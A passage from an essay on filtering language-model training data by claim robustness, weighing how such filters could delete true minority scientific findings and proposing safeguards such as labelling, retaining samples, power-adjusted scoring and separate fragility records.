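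These filters measure quality or harm, not robustness, and a mention of a person is not a research finding. The results therefore can't show how many minority findings a robustness filter would delete. But they suggest that developers should check what a filter removes from each group of documents, including documents that make claims few others repeat. Two robustness filters might also remove quite different claims, since one toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged.

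### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to label low-scoring claims instead of deleting them. In the example of 1,000 minority claims, a filter based on the working estimate would delete 633, including 33 true ones. With labels, a well-calibrated model could instead give those 633 claims a probability of about 5% and the other 367 a probability of 18%. Llama 3 is a partial precedent because, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, its developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later. However, models may give the labels too much or too little weight.

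A developer who does filter could reserve a share of the training data for low-scoring claims. Keeping a random 20% of the 633 would save about 7 of the 33 true claims and 120 false ones. Keeping at least one document for every claim and deleting only the repetitions would probably be better, because it would preserve every minority finding while still reducing the influence of fragile claims that appear on hundreds of websites.

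Adjusting scores for statistical power would address the cause of the problem. When a result loses significance in half of the sample, the score should depend on how likely that was if the effect is real. In the small study with 80% power, this loss happens to 39% of real effects and 66% of lucky results, so the odds that the claim is true should fall by only about 40%. In the study four times as large, it happens to about 2% of real effects, so the odds should fall by a factor of nearly 30. A claim that started with a 10% chance of being true would drop to 6% in the small study and 0.4% in the large one.

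To make this adjustment, the scorers need an estimate of the true effect. Typical effects from replications in the same field would be a better guide than the published estimate, which is often too large and would make a small study look more powerful than it was.

Finally, developers could record fragility and support separately. Each claim's record might include the share of specifications that reverse its sign, the share that only make it lose significance, the number of independent datasets, and the number of documents that repeat it. It should also show whether anyone has re-run the analysis, to distinguish untested claims from those that failed. For the ulcer claim in 1984, the record would have shown a strong link with gastritis, one dataset and no test of cause and effect.

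Separate records would also help developers decide what to re-analyse next. If a program estimated the scores from text, it would reject 564 of the 1,000 minority claims, including 42 true ones. Running full grids on all 564 would cost about $31,000, at $55 each, if the data were available.
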